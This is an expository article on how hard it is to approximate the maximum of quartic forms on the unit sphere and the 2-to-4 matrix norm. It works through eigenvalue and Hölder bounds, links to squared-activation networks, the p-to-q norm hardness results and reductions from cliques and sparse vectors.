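# Inapproximability of quartic polynomial maximization and the 2-to-4 norm

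## Quartic polynomials on the sphere, the 2-to-4 norm and network outputs

A quartic form is a polynomial in which every term has degree exactly four, such as x₁⁴ + 3x₁²x₂² − x₁x₂³. The unit sphere is the set of points at distance one from the origin. Finding the largest value that a quartic form takes on the sphere is a basic problem in continuous optimization, with applications in quantum information, graph theory, robust statistics and the analysis of small neural networks. No efficient algorithm computes this value exactly on every input unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Researchers don't yet know whether an efficient algorithm can come within a factor of two of the maximum, within a factor of a hundred, or only within a factor that grows with the number of variables.

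Researchers know more about the same question on other domains. On the simplex (the nonnegative vectors whose coordinates add to one), polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the maximum of a polynomial of any fixed degree as closely as desired. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025) calls approximability on the sphere "poorly understood in comparison". Much of the evidence about the sphere concerns quartic forms that come from the 2-to-4 norm of a matrix.

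### Why degree two is easy

Multiplying x by λ multiplies a quartic form by λ⁴, so the form's values on the sphere determine all its other values. The sphere is closed and bounded, so the form attains its maximum at some point on it. Majumdar (2026) points out in *Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard* that the difficulty lies in determining this maximum.

For quadratic forms there is no such difficulty. A quadratic form is xᵀQx for a symmetric matrix Q. Let v₁, …, vₙ be perpendicular unit eigenvectors of Q, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. Then

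xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ⟨vᵢ,x⟩².

On the sphere, the weights ⟨vᵢ,x⟩² are nonnegative and add to one, so the value of the form is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. Its maximum is λ₁, attained at x = v₁. Standard software computes λ₁ quickly even for large matrices.

The same method gives an upper bound in degree four. Collect the n² products xᵢxⱼ into a vector, written x⊗x, which also has length one. The quartic form is then a quadratic form in x⊗x, with some n² × n² matrix M, and the largest eigenvalue of M is an upper bound on the maximum. The bound may be too large, because the top eigenvector of M has n² entries and few such vectors have the form x⊗x. *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications* (Barak, Brandão and colleagues, 2014) describes this gap in quantum terms. Product vectors x⊗y correspond to unentangled states of two particles, and the eigenvalue bound is too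 large when an entangled state attains a larger value than every unentangled one.

### The 2-to-4 norm

For a vector y, write ‖y‖₂ for the usual Euclidean length (Σ yᵢ²)^(1/2) and ‖y‖₄ for (Σ yᵢ⁴)^(1/4). Let A be a matrix with m rows a₁, …, aₘ and n columns. The i-th entry of Ax is the inner product ⟨aᵢ,x⟩, and therefore

‖Ax‖₄⁴ = Σᵢ ⟨aᵢ,x⟩⁴.

Each summand is the fourth power of a linear expression in x, so every term in the expansion has degree four and the sum is a quartic form. The 2-to-4 norm of A, written ‖A‖₂→₄, is the largest value of ‖Ax‖₄ over all x with ‖x‖₂ = 1. Its fourth power is the maximum of this quartic form on the sphere.

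Not every nonnegative quartic form arises in this way. For example, x₁²x₂² is zero at the points (1,0) and (0,1). If it were a sum of fourth powers ⟨aᵢ,x⟩⁴, every aᵢ would have to be perpendicular to both points, and the sum would be zero everywhere. The 2-to-4 norm is therefore a special case, so an algorithm for all quartic forms also handles the 2-to-4 norm, and a proof that the 2-to-4 norm is hard to approximate also applies to quartic forms in general.

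Two related norms are easy to compute. If one measures Ax by its Euclidean length, the maximum is the largest singular value of A, the square root of the top eigenvalue of AᵀA. If one measures Ax by its largest entry in absolute value, the maximum is the length of the longest row of A. In *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm*, Hopkins and Tiegel (2026) study the exponents between these two cases, which include 4. They also interpret the 2-to-4 norm statistically. If the rows of A are m data points, ‖A‖₂→₄⁴ divided by m is the largest average fourth power of the data along any direction. An upper bound on this quantity limits how heavy the tails of the data can be, and algorithms that estimate a mean from partly corrupted data rely on such bounds.

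### The norm as the output of a network

Take a small network that receives x, computes the inner products ⟨aᵢ,x⟩ and squares each one, so that its first layer outputs hᵢ = ⟨aᵢ,x⟩². Let the next layer square the hᵢ and add them. The result is

Σᵢ hᵢ² = Σᵢ ⟨aᵢ,x⟩⁴ = ‖Ax‖₄⁴.

The largest output over inputs of length one is the fourth power of the 2-to-4 norm. For inputs of length r it is r⁴ times as large.

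The second squaring layer is unnecessary, because the Euclidean length of the vector h is (Σᵢ hᵢ²)^(1/2) = ‖Ax‖₄². The maximum length of a single quadratic layer's output over all unit inputs is therefore the square of the 2-to-4 norm of A.

The difficulty depends on how the next layer uses h. If it only adds the hᵢ, the output is the quadratic form Σᵢ⟨aᵢ,x⟩² = xᵀAᵀAx. *Algebraic Expressivity Certificates for Shallow Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses this identity to rewrite a shallow squared-activation network as a single matrix. Projecting h onto any fixed direction u is just as easy, since ⟨u,h⟩ = xᵀ(Σᵢ uᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ)x is also a quadratic form. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) built an interpretability method on this fact in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. Their layers multiply two linear maps of the input entry by entry, (Wx)⊙(Vx), and squaring is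 the case W = V. For each output direction, such as the score for one handwritten digit, they form the corresponding matrix and use its eigenvectors to identify the input patterns that drive the score.

The length of h, however, is the largest value of ⟨u,h⟩ over all unit vectors u, so maximizing it means choosing u and x together. Each fixed u gives an eigenvalue problem, but the difficulty comes from searching over the infinitely many choices of u.

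In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) define a polynomial neural network as alternating linear maps, with optional constant offsets called biases, and an activation t ↦ tᵈ on each coordinate. With d = 2, no biases and two squaring layers, every output is a quartic form. Conversely, if the weights may have either sign, these networks produce all quartic forms, because any quartic form is a sum of products q₁q₂ of quadratic forms. Each product equals ((q₁+q₂)² − (q₁−q₂)²)/4, and each quadratic form is a signed sum of squares of linear forms. Biases add terms of lower degree. Pearce and colleagues absorb them by appending a constant 1 to the input, which restores homogeneity but fixes one coordinate, so the domain is no longer the whole sphere.

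Worst-case values of such polynomials matter for verification. Alexandr and colleagues certify a classifier at a test point by showing that the winning class scores higher than every other class throughout a ball around the point, which amounts to bounding the minimum of a polynomial. *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the state of a network with a cubic activation over up to 20 stages, with each input between −1 and 1. The unit sphere has a simpler constraint than either of these domains.

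### Examples in the plane, and the Hölder bound

Small cases show what the norm measures. Let e₁ and e₂ be the coordinate directions of the plane, and let A have the four rows e₁, e₂, (e₁+e₂)/√2 and (e₁−e₂)/√2. For a point x = (s,t) the form is

s⁴ + t⁴ + (s+t)⁴/4 + (s−t)⁴/4 = 1.5s⁴ + 3s²t² + 1.5t⁴ = 1.5(s²+t²)².

On the unit circle this equals 1.5 everywhere. Every input is a worst case, and the 2-to-4 norm is 1.5^(1/4), about 1.107.

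With only the rows e₁ and e₂, the form becomes s⁴ + t⁴, which equals 1 − 2s²t² on the circle. It ranges from 1/2 on the diagonals to 1 on the axes, so the norm is 1.

A simple upper bound comes from Hölder's inequality. In the sum Σᵢ⟨aᵢ,x⟩⁴, pull out the largest of the squares ⟨aᵢ,x⟩². What remains is Σᵢ⟨aᵢ,x⟩², at most σ², where σ is the largest singular value of A. The factor in front is at most R², where R is the length of the longest row. Hence

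‖A‖₂→₄⁴ ≤ σ²R².

For the two-row matrix, σ = R = 1 and the bound is exact. For the four-row matrix, AᵀA is twice the identity, so σ² = 2, and the rows have length one. The Hölder bound is therefore 2, while the true value is 1.5.

The eigenvalue bound from the matrix M also gives 2 in the four-row case, where the true maximum is 1.5. The top eigenvector of M is (e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂)/√2, which is a maximally entangled state of two qubits in quantum terms. The whole gap arises because the eigenvalue bound allows such vectors, while the quartic problem allows only vectors of the form x⊗x.

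The Hölder bound can be much worse than that. Suppose the rows are e₁ and 10,000 copies of e₂/10. The fourth powers from the copies add up to 10,000 · t⁴/10,000 = t⁴, so the form is again s⁴ + t⁴, with maximum 1. But σ² = 10,000/100 = 100 and R = 1, so the Hölder bound is 100. The gap arises because many small rows can greatly increase the singular value while adding little to the sum of fourth powers.

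This example is nearly the worst case for the Hölder bound, σ²R². Write T for the true value ‖A‖₂→₄⁴. Taking x along the longest row gives T ≥ R⁴. Taking x along the top singular direction and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives T ≥ σ⁴/m. Multiplying the two gives σ⁴R⁴ ≤ mT², so the Hölder bound never exceeds √m · T. For the norm itself, the factor is the fourth root of √m, which is m^(1/8). Hopkins and Tiegel quote the same factor for an interpolation argument that they trace to Steinberg.

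### Spiky vectors, and two ways to normalize

Suppose that A is a projector onto a subspace W of ℝᵐ, so that Ax = x for every x in W. The 2-to-4 norm is then the largest ‖x‖₄ among unit vectors in W. A unit vector spread evenly over k coordinates has entries of size 1/√k there, so its fourth powers add up to k · 1/k² = 1/k. This sum falls from 1 when k = 1 to 1/m when k = m. A large norm therefore means that W contains a vector with its weight concentrated on few coordinates. Jeronimo, Wu and Xu (2026), in *An Argmax Principle for Sum-of-Squares Relaxations on the Sphere*, treat the norm as an analytic measure of sparsity for this reason, writing k as a fraction δ of the m coordinates, which gives ‖v‖₄⁴ = 1/(δm). Barak and colleagues compare the search for such a vector to finding the shortest word in a linear code, a well-known hard problem about sparse vectors over finite fields.

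In the two-row example, the input e₁ produces the spiky output (1,0) and the diagonal input produces the flat output (1,1)/√2, so the form is twice as large at e₁. The four-row matrix sends every unit input to a vector of length √2. After each output is rescaled to length one, the fourth powers of its entries sum to 3/8, a little above the 1/4 of a perfectly flat vector with four entries, so all the outputs are equally and only mildly spiky.

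The literature uses two normalizations, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. Counting norms add the powers of the entries, as above. Expectation norms average them, so the expectation version of ‖y‖₄ is m^(−1/4) times the counting version. Counting norms satisfy ‖y‖₄ ≤ ‖y‖₂, and the inequality reverses for expectation norms. Barak and colleagues mostly use expectation norms for functions and counting norms for vectors. Hopkins and Tiegel keep the input x at ordinary length one and average only over the output. The four-row matrix has the larger quartic maximum under counting norms (1.5 against 1) but the smaller one when averaging over the rows (0.375 against 0.5). For a single matrix, the ratio between a computed bound and the true value is the same under both conventions, since both numbers change by the same constant factor. Fixed thresholds and comparisons between matrices with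 different numbers of rows do depend on the convention. Norms here are counting norms unless stated otherwise.

### What counts as an approximation

A multiplicative guarantee with approximation factor α means that, on every input, the computed bound is between the true maximum and α times that maximum. The factor depends on the quantity being bounded. A factor of α for the norm corresponds to α⁴ for the quartic value and α² for the length of a single quadratic layer's output. A factor of 2 for the norm is therefore a factor of 16 for the output of the two-layer network. Hopkins and Tiegel achieve a factor of d^(1/8) for the norm in polynomial time, where d is the number of columns. With 10,000 columns, this is about 3.2 for the norm and 100 for the quartic value. When ε is small, a factor of 1+ε for the norm corresponds to only about 1+4ε for the quartic value.

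*Hardness of Approximation for Polynomial Optimization over Sphere* (2026) distinguishes finding a point where the polynomial is large from computing an upper bound on its maximum. A point found by local search proves that the maximum is at least the value there, but the value at some other point may be much larger. Safety claims about a network need the upper bound. Hopkins and Tiegel call a procedure a certificate if its output is never below the true norm, and they judge its quality by how large that output can be when the true norm is at most 1.

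An additive guarantee allows a fixed amount of error instead of a ratio. Barak and colleagues prove one for the quartic value with error at most ε · σ²R², which is ε times the Hölder bound. This is useful when the Hölder bound is close to the true value. In the four-row example, ε = 0.1 allows an error of up to 0.2 on a value of 1.5, but in the example with 10,001 rows, the same ε allows an error of up to 10 on a value of 1. The additive guarantee becomes multiplicative only on matrices for which the Hölder bound was already good.

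The (c, C) guarantee measures the norm against the matrix itself. Barak, Brandão and colleagues (2013), in an earlier version of their paper, let σ_min be the smallest nonzero singular value of A and require an algorithm to tell apart two cases, for constants c < C:

- ‖A‖₂→₄ ≤ c · σ_min
- ‖A‖₂→₄ ≥ C · σ_min

An algorithm gives a "good approximation" if it achieves this for some c and C independent of the dimension. The norms and the singular value here use expectation normalization, so the ratio ‖A‖₂→₄/σ_min is at least 1. Written in counting norms, the same ratio is m^(1/4)‖A‖₂→₄/σ_min. Its fourth power is 1.5 for the four-row matrix and 2 for the two-row matrix.

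This is a weaker requirement than a multiplicative guarantee. An algorithm that estimates the norm within a factor smaller than C/c can decide between the two cases by computing σ_min and comparing, but an algorithm that decides between them need not give a good estimate. For example, the matrix with rows e₁ and e₂/1000 has norm 1 and σ_min = 1/1000, so for moderate C it falls into the second case, and a correct answer gives almost no information about the size of the norm. This complication disappears for projectors, whose nonzero singular values are all 1. Hopkins and Tiegel drop σ_min altogether and ask only whether the norm is at most 1 or at least γ, which they find sufficient for their intended applications.

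### The injective tensor norm

Many hardness results about quartic forms began as results about tensors. A tensor T of order r is an array of numbers with r indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2. It defines a multilinear form T(x₁, …, xᵣ), a function of r vectors that is linear in each of them. The injective tensor norm of T, which many papers call the spectral norm, is the largest value of |T(x₁, …, xᵣ)| over unit vectors x₁, …, xᵣ. For r = 1 it is the length of a vector, and for r = 2 it is the largest singular value of a matrix. Computing it is NP-hard for every r ≥ 3.

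A tensor is symmetric if permuting its indices leaves its entries unchanged. Symmetric tensors of order four correspond one to one with quartic forms through p(x) = T(x,x,x,x). The four arguments in the definition of the injective norm may differ, but Banach proved that for symmetric tensors some choice with all four equal attains the maximum. The injective norm of T therefore equals the maximum of |p| on the unit sphere. In particular, ‖A‖₂→₄⁴ is the injective norm of the tensor Σᵢ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ.

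Barak and colleagues also express the same quantity using the order-three tensor Σᵢ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗eᵢ, whose injective norm is ‖A‖₂→₄². This tensor again represents the single quadratic layer, with the input x in the first two arguments and the readout direction u in the third. Fixing u leaves a matrix, and maximizing over all three arguments together gives the greatest length of the layer's output.

### NP-hardness, reductions and gap problems

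Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of truth values to n variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula. Each clause has three literals, as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". There are 2ⁿ possible assignments, but checking any one of them is fast. 3-SAT is therefore in NP, the class of problems where every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps at most some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

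A reduction from one problem to another is a fast procedure that turns each instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. An algorithm for the second problem then also solves the first. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Since every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, a reduction from 3-SAT is enough to prove NP-hardness. *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) uses reductions to show that many computations that are easy for matrices, including finding eigenvalues, singular values, rank and the spectral norm, are NP-hard for arrays with three indices.

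To fit a maximum into this framework, one asks whether it reaches a given rational threshold. The exact value may be irrational, as 1.5^(1/4) is, so a program could not print it in full anyway. Majumdar gives a compact example of how a quartic threshold can encode another problem. Given symmetric matrices Q₁, …, Qᵣ, form

p(z) = B‖z‖⁴ − Σᵢ (zᵀQᵢz)².

On the sphere, the first term is the constant B. The subtracted squares are all zero exactly when z solves every equation zᵀQᵢz = 0. The maximum of p is therefore B if the equations have a common solution of length one, and less than B otherwise. An algorithm that decides whether the maximum is B therefore also decides whether such a solution exists.

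The construction gives no lower bound on how far the maximum falls below B in the second case. The maximum might be B minus a billionth, and an algorithm with an error of one percent could not tell the two cases apart. The hardness of exact computation therefore does not imply that rough approximation is hard.

Ruling out approximation requires a gap problem, in which the norm is promised to be either at least C or at most c, and the task is to tell which. Suppose a reduction maps satisfiable 3-SAT formulas to matrices with norm at least C and unsatisfiable ones to matrices with norm at most c. Then an algorithm that computes an upper bound on the norm within a factor smaller than C/c decides 3-SAT, because the bound is at least C when the formula is satisfiable and less than (C/c) · c = C when it is not.

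The strength of the hardness result depends on the size of the matrix as well as the width of the gap. If a formula with n variables yields a matrix whose size is a fixed power of n, a polynomial-time approximation algorithm would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so the gap problem is NP-hard. If the matrix is much larger, the same algorithm would take longer to solve 3-SAT, and the hardness result depends on the assumption that 3-SAT has no algorithm that fast. For a constant gap, Barak and colleagues use matrices of size exp(√n · poly log n), where poly log n is a fixed power of log n, so a polynomial-time algorithm that gives a good approximation of the 2-to-4 norm would solve 3-SAT in time of the same form.

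## What NP-hardness proofs reach: near-exact values and nearby norms

NP-hardness proofs rule out efficient algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which was still an open problem on December 3, 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Existing proofs show that approximating the 2-to-4 norm is NP-hard only when the approximation must be almost exact. For many norms with slightly different exponents, they show that approximation within every constant factor is NP-hard.

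### Cliques as maxima of quartic forms

A clique in a graph is a set of vertices in which every two share an edge. Finding the size ω of the largest clique is NP-hard. Computational Complexity gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, for which no known method is much faster than trying every group of 300.

In 1965 Motzkin and Straus expressed ω as the maximum of a polynomial. In its quartic version, each vertex i has a variable xᵢ, and the form is

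p(x) = 2 Σ xᵢ²xⱼ², summed over the edges ij.

Its maximum on the unit sphere is 1 − 1/ω. The numbers yᵢ = xᵢ² are nonnegative weights on the vertices that sum to 1. Giving each vertex of a largest clique weight 1/ω attains this maximum, because the clique has ω(ω−1)/2 edges and each contributes 2/ω², for a total of 1 − 1/ω.

No other division of the weight gives a larger value. Suppose two vertices with no edge between them both carry weight. The form contains no product of their two weights, so it changes linearly as weight moves from one to the other. Moving weight in at least one direction therefore doesn't lower the form, and this can continue until one of the two vertices has none left. Repeating this leaves weight only on a clique of some size k. There the form equals 1 − Σ yᵢ², which is at most 1 − 1/k ≤ 1 − 1/ω.

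An algorithm that computed the maximum of every quartic form exactly would therefore find ω. But the maxima for consecutive clique sizes are close together. The maximum is 2/3 when ω = 3 and 3/4 when ω = 4, so an algorithm needs an approximation factor below 9/8 to tell them apart. In general, the maxima for ω and ω + 1 differ by 1/(ω(ω+1)), and their ratio is 1 + 1/(ω²−1). Distinguishing a largest clique of 299 vertices from one of 300 requires an accuracy of about one part in 89,000.

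Even stronger hardness results for cliques can't show that approximating the maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard, because the maximum depends on the clique size ω only through 1 − 1/ω. The thesis *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (Ghosh, 2025) recounts Håstad's result that it is hard to approximate the largest independent set (a clique in the complementary graph) within a factor n^(1−ε). But cliques of size 100 and 1,000,000 give maxima of 0.99 and 0.999999, which differ by only about one percent. For two maxima to differ by a factor of 1.1, the smaller must be below 1/1.1, so its graph must have ω ≤ 10. An algorithm can check this in polynomial time by trying every set of 11 vertices, and the same argument works for any other constant factor above 1, with a different set size.

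### From quartic forms to the 2-to-4 norm

Like x₁²x₂², the clique form doesn't come from a 2-to-4 norm. Adding a multiple of ‖x‖₂⁴, which is constant on the sphere, repairs this. Start from the identity

12xᵢ²xⱼ² = (xᵢ+xⱼ)⁴ + (xᵢ−xⱼ)⁴ − 2xᵢ⁴ − 2xⱼ⁴.

Summing over edges writes p as a sum of fourth powers minus dᵢ/3 times each xᵢ⁴, where dᵢ is the number of edges at vertex i. A second identity supplies the missing fourth powers:

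(3/2)‖x‖₂⁴ = Σ xᵢ⁴ + ½ · (average of (±x₁ ± … ± xₙ)⁴ over all choices of signs).

In the plane, this is the four-row matrix of the previous section, whose form was 1.5 everywhere on the circle. Let D be the largest number of edges at any vertex. Adding (D/2)‖x‖₂⁴ to p contributes D/3 of every xᵢ⁴, enough to cancel all the negative terms. The result is ‖Ax‖₄⁴ for an explicit matrix A, with

‖A‖₂→₄⁴ = D/2 + 1 − 1/ω.

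Using all 2ⁿ choices of signs would make A far too large, but a family of polynomially many choices has the same average if any four of the signs are independent.

So computing the 2-to-4 norm exactly is also NP-hard, but the shift narrows the gap further. With D = 10, the fourth power of the norm is about 5.67 for ω = 3 and 5.75 for ω = 4, a ratio of 1.015. The ratio of the norms themselves is 1.004.

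The same shift works for any quartic form, because every quartic form is a signed sum of fourth powers. Computing the 2-to-4 norm exactly is therefore as hard as maximizing a general quartic form. The argument doesn't extend to constant-factor approximation, because the shift can shrink the ratio between two forms' maxima. For example, adding 100 to maxima of 1 and 2 gives 101 and 102.

Barak and colleagues proved the first published hardness result for the 2-to-4 norm, in work first announced in 2012. Until then, no hardness result existed for any norm of this kind whose output exponent exceeds its input exponent, even for computing exact values. Near-exact approximation was already known to be NP-hard for other polynomial optimization problems, including some about general tensors. Barak and colleagues reduced computing the injective norm of a general tensor to computing that of the special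 tensors that correspond to 2-to-4 norms. It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the 2-to-4 norm within a factor of 1 + 1/n^1.01 unless P = NP. This factor is about 1.0009 for n = 1,000 and tends to 1 as n grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with a fixed error of one percent.

Complexity theorists often widen a small gap by combining copies of an instance. For the 2-to-4 norm, the tensor product A⊗A has norm ‖A‖₂→₄², so taking k copies raises the ratio between the two cases to the power k. It also raises the number of rows and columns to the power k. Turning a gap of 1 + 1/n^1.01 into a constant takes about n^1.01 copies, which makes the matrix exponentially large. If a reduction starts with a constant gap, a fixed number of copies reaches any larger constant, and the matrix stays polynomial in size.

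### The map of p-to-q norms

The 2-to-4 norm is one of the p-to-q norms. The p-to-q norm of a matrix A is the largest value of ‖Ax‖_q/‖x‖_p, where ‖x‖_p = (Σ|xᵢ|^p)^(1/p). *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh et al., 2018) summarizes the known results for these norms. How hard a norm is to approximate depends mainly on which exponent is larger and whether 2 lies between them.

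| Exponents | Constant-factor algorithm? | NP-hardness |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 or q = ∞ | Yes, exact | None |
| p ≥ q, with 2 between them | Yes, factor below 1.79 | Certain constants slightly above 1 |
| p ≥ q, with 2 outside | None known | Every constant |
| p < q, with 2 outside | None known | Every constant, by randomized reductions in general |
| p < q, with 2 between them or equal to one | None known | No constant |

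The last row includes the 2-to-4 norm. The third and fourth rows leave out the exponents 1 and ∞ where the first row applies.

When p ≥ 2 ≥ q, the approximation factors that algorithms achieve for the p-to-q norm are close to the hardness bounds. Let γᵣ = (E|g|ʳ)^(1/r), where g is a standard normal variable, and let p* be the dual exponent, so 1/p + 1/p* = 1. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues prove that approximating the norm within any factor below 1/(γ_{p*}γ_q) is NP-hard. Steinberg's algorithm achieves this factor when p or q equals 2. For the 2-to-1 norm, the factor is √(π/2), about 1.25. The ∞-to-1 norm is NP-hard to approximate within any factor below π/2, about 1.57, while a semidefinite program approximates it within 1.783.

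Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan proved that when p ≥ q and 2 lies outside the interval [q, p], approximating the norm within any constant factor is NP-hard. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0, assuming that some NP problem has no quasipolynomial-time algorithm, that is, one running in time 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. This factor grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

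The norms with p < q are called hypercontractive, after the inequalities that bound them. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues prove that when 1 < p ≤ q < 2 or 2 < p ≤ q < ∞, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the p-to-q norm within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) unless every NP problem has a randomized quasipolynomial-time algorithm. When q is an even integer, they prove the same result with "deterministic" in place of "randomized". This case includes the 3-to-4 and 2.01-to-4 norms.

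The 2.01-to-4 and 2-to-4 norms of a matrix with n columns differ by a factor of at most n^0.0025, which is less than four percent for a million columns. But hardness concerns arbitrarily large n, and n^0.0025 eventually exceeds every constant, so the hardness of the 2.01-to-4 norm implies nothing about approximating the 2-to-4 norm within a constant factor.

### How the proof works when p is above 2

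The proof starts from Label Cover, in which each vertex of a graph receives a label from a fixed list and each edge allows only certain pairs of labels. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some labelling satisfies every edge from graphs where every labelling satisfies at most a tiny fraction of the edges.

Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues encode a labelling as a long vector with one block per vertex. With R labels, each block lists a function's values on all 2^R patterns of R signs. Label i corresponds to the i-th dictator function, which returns the i-th sign. The matrix A keeps the linear part of each function and projects onto the vectors whose blocks are consistent along the edges.

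These proofs compare Ax with x using the 2-to-r norm for an exponent r below 2, with averages in place of sums. If a labelling satisfies every edge, the corresponding vector x has all entries ±1 and Ax = x, so the norm is at least 1. If no labelling satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the edges, the norm is at most γᵣ plus a small error, where γ₁ is about 0.80.

The constant γᵣ comes from the central limit theorem. A linear function that depends a little on each of many signs behaves like a normal variable, and its r-norm is about γᵣ times its 2-norm. To exceed this ratio, a function must depend heavily on a few signs, which give candidate labels for the vertex. If this happened at many vertices, one could use these candidates to construct a labelling that satisfies too many edges.

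Putting all of a vector's weight on a few blocks is counterproductive when r < 2, because a vector supported on a fraction δ of its coordinates has an r-norm of at most δ^(1/r − 1/2) times its 2-norm. With r = 1 and δ = 1/100, the ratio is at most 0.1.

The 2-to-r norm of any matrix equals the p-to-2 norm of its transpose, where p = r*. Since r is below 2, p is above 2. The matrix A is symmetric, so it also gives a gap of nearly 1/γ_{p*} for the p-to-2 norm.

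Multiplying A by a matrix B with ‖By‖_q ≈ ‖y‖₂ for every vector y changes the output exponent from 2 to q, because the p-to-q norm of BA is then approximately the p-to-2 norm of A. By Milman's version of a theorem of Dvoretzky, a suitably scaled random B with n^O(q) rows has this property with high probability. For q = 4, no randomness is needed, because the identity for (3/2)‖x‖₂⁴ gives an explicit B with ‖By‖₄ = ‖y‖₂.

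Tensor products then amplify the gap to any constant, because the norm of A⊗A is the square of the norm of A whenever p ≤ q. To reach a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), the number of copies has to grow as a power of log n, which makes the matrix quasipolynomial in size. Hardness for this factor therefore needs the stronger assumption.

### Why the method stops at p = 2

The gap before amplification is 1/γ_{p*}, which is about 1.11 for p = 3 and 1.02 for p = 2.1. For p = 2 it is exactly 1, so there is no gap to amplify. This is because the intermediate problem at p = 2 is to compute the 2-to-2 norm of A, which is its largest singular value. Multiplying by B turns this into a 2-to-4 norm with the same value, which anyone who knows A can compute quickly.

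One could try to reduce Label Cover directly to the 2-to-4 norm, skipping the intermediate problem. *On approximability of the Permanent of PSD matrices* (2024) draws on work by Briët, Regev and Saket for a suitable starting point, the NP-hard problem of distinguishing subspaces that contain a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere in each block from subspaces in which no vector comes close to having this structure. The position of the 1 in each block encodes a label. Maximizing the 4-norm favors this structure within a block, since at fixed 2-norm the 4-norm is largest when only one entry is nonzero.

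Across the blocks, the 4-norm is larger for vectors concentrated on a few vertices, but the reduction needs vectors that label all of them. With 1,000 vertices, the encoded labelling is spread evenly over 1,000 entries, so after scaling to length one its fourth powers sum to only 1/1000. For a vector with a single entry of 1, the sum is 1, even though the vector labels only one vertex. If the subspace contains a vector close to this one, the 2-to-4 norm is large whether or not a good labelling exists.

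The consistency constraints force the blocks at the two ends of an edge to agree, which excludes some of these vectors. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues judge that excluding all of them would take a very high density of constraints, and nobody has proved Label Cover hard at such densities. This obstacle applies to one method of proof and isn't evidence that the 2-to-4 norm is easy. The existing hardness results for constant factors at p = 2 either use a reduction from 3-SAT to much larger matrices or rely on the conjecture that small-set expansion is hard.

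### Sparse vectors in real subspaces

Some researchers have studied the problem of unwanted sparse vectors using a simpler measure of sparsity, the number of nonzero entries. Bhattiprolu and Lee proved in 2024 that approximating the sparsest nonzero vector in a real subspace is NP-hard within every constant factor, under randomized reductions. Earlier proofs covered only the exact problem. *Inapproximability of Finding Sparse Vectors in Codes, Subspaces, and Lattices* (Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and colleagues, 2024) combines this result with a version for finite fields.

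The reduction doesn't use the PCP theorem, the usual source of constant gaps in hardness proofs. It starts from a system of quadratic equations, which is NP-hard to solve exactly. An equation xᵀQx = 0 is linear in the matrix X = xxᵀ, so the matrices that satisfy all the equations form a subspace. The rank-one matrices in this subspace correspond to solutions of the original system. The subspace also contains higher-rank matrices that don't, and the reduction has to make these less sparse.

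The reduction uses a code C, a subspace whose nonzero vectors all have at least d nonzero entries. It encodes x as a vector y in C with only slightly more than d nonzero entries, and replaces xxᵀ by yyᵀ, which has slightly more than d² nonzero entries. Suppose also that, for some α > 1, any two linearly independent vectors in C have nonzero entries in at least αd coordinates between them. A matrix of rank two or more whose rows and columns lie in C has two linearly independent columns, so at least αd of its rows are nonzero. Each of these rows is in C and has at least d nonzero entries, so the matrix has at least αd² nonzero entries. With d = 100 and α = 1.9, a solution gives a matrix with just over 10,000 nonzero entries, while a spurious matrix of rank two or more has at least 19,000.

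Over the real numbers, a general subspace doesn't guarantee any α above 1. The main technical result is a code with α close to 2, formed by the vectors orthogonal to a suitable collection of random ±1 vectors. Unlike the clique construction, this one starts from an exact problem and directly produces a constant gap, which tensor products then widen.

A vector with many nonzero entries can still have a large 4-norm relative to its length. For example, a vector with one entry of 1 and a million entries of 10⁻⁶ has a 4-norm of almost exactly 1 after scaling to length one. A subspace in which every vector has many nonzero entries can therefore have a 2-to-4 norm as large as that of a subspace containing a sparse vector. The theorem doesn't exclude such vectors, so it doesn't imply hardness for the 2-to-4 norm.

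The difference disappears for lattices, whose vectors here have integer entries. A nonzero integer is at least 1 in absolute value, so a vector with many nonzero entries has a large p-norm. Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and colleagues use this to derive hardness for the shortest vector problem (SVP), which asks for the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice. *Polynomial-Factor Deterministic NP-Hardness for SVP in Every ℓp Norm with p>2* (Hair and Sahai, August 2026), whose main results an OpenAI model discovered, proves much stronger hardness. For lattices of rank M, it shows that approximating SVP within a factor of M^ε is NP-hard for every ε below both (p−2)/(4p) and 1/8. The upper limit on ε is 1/8 at p = 4 and falls to zero as p approaches 2. Since SVP minimizes length over integer vectors, the result doesn't transfer to maximizing a norm over the sphere.

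### A measure that tiny entries can't fool

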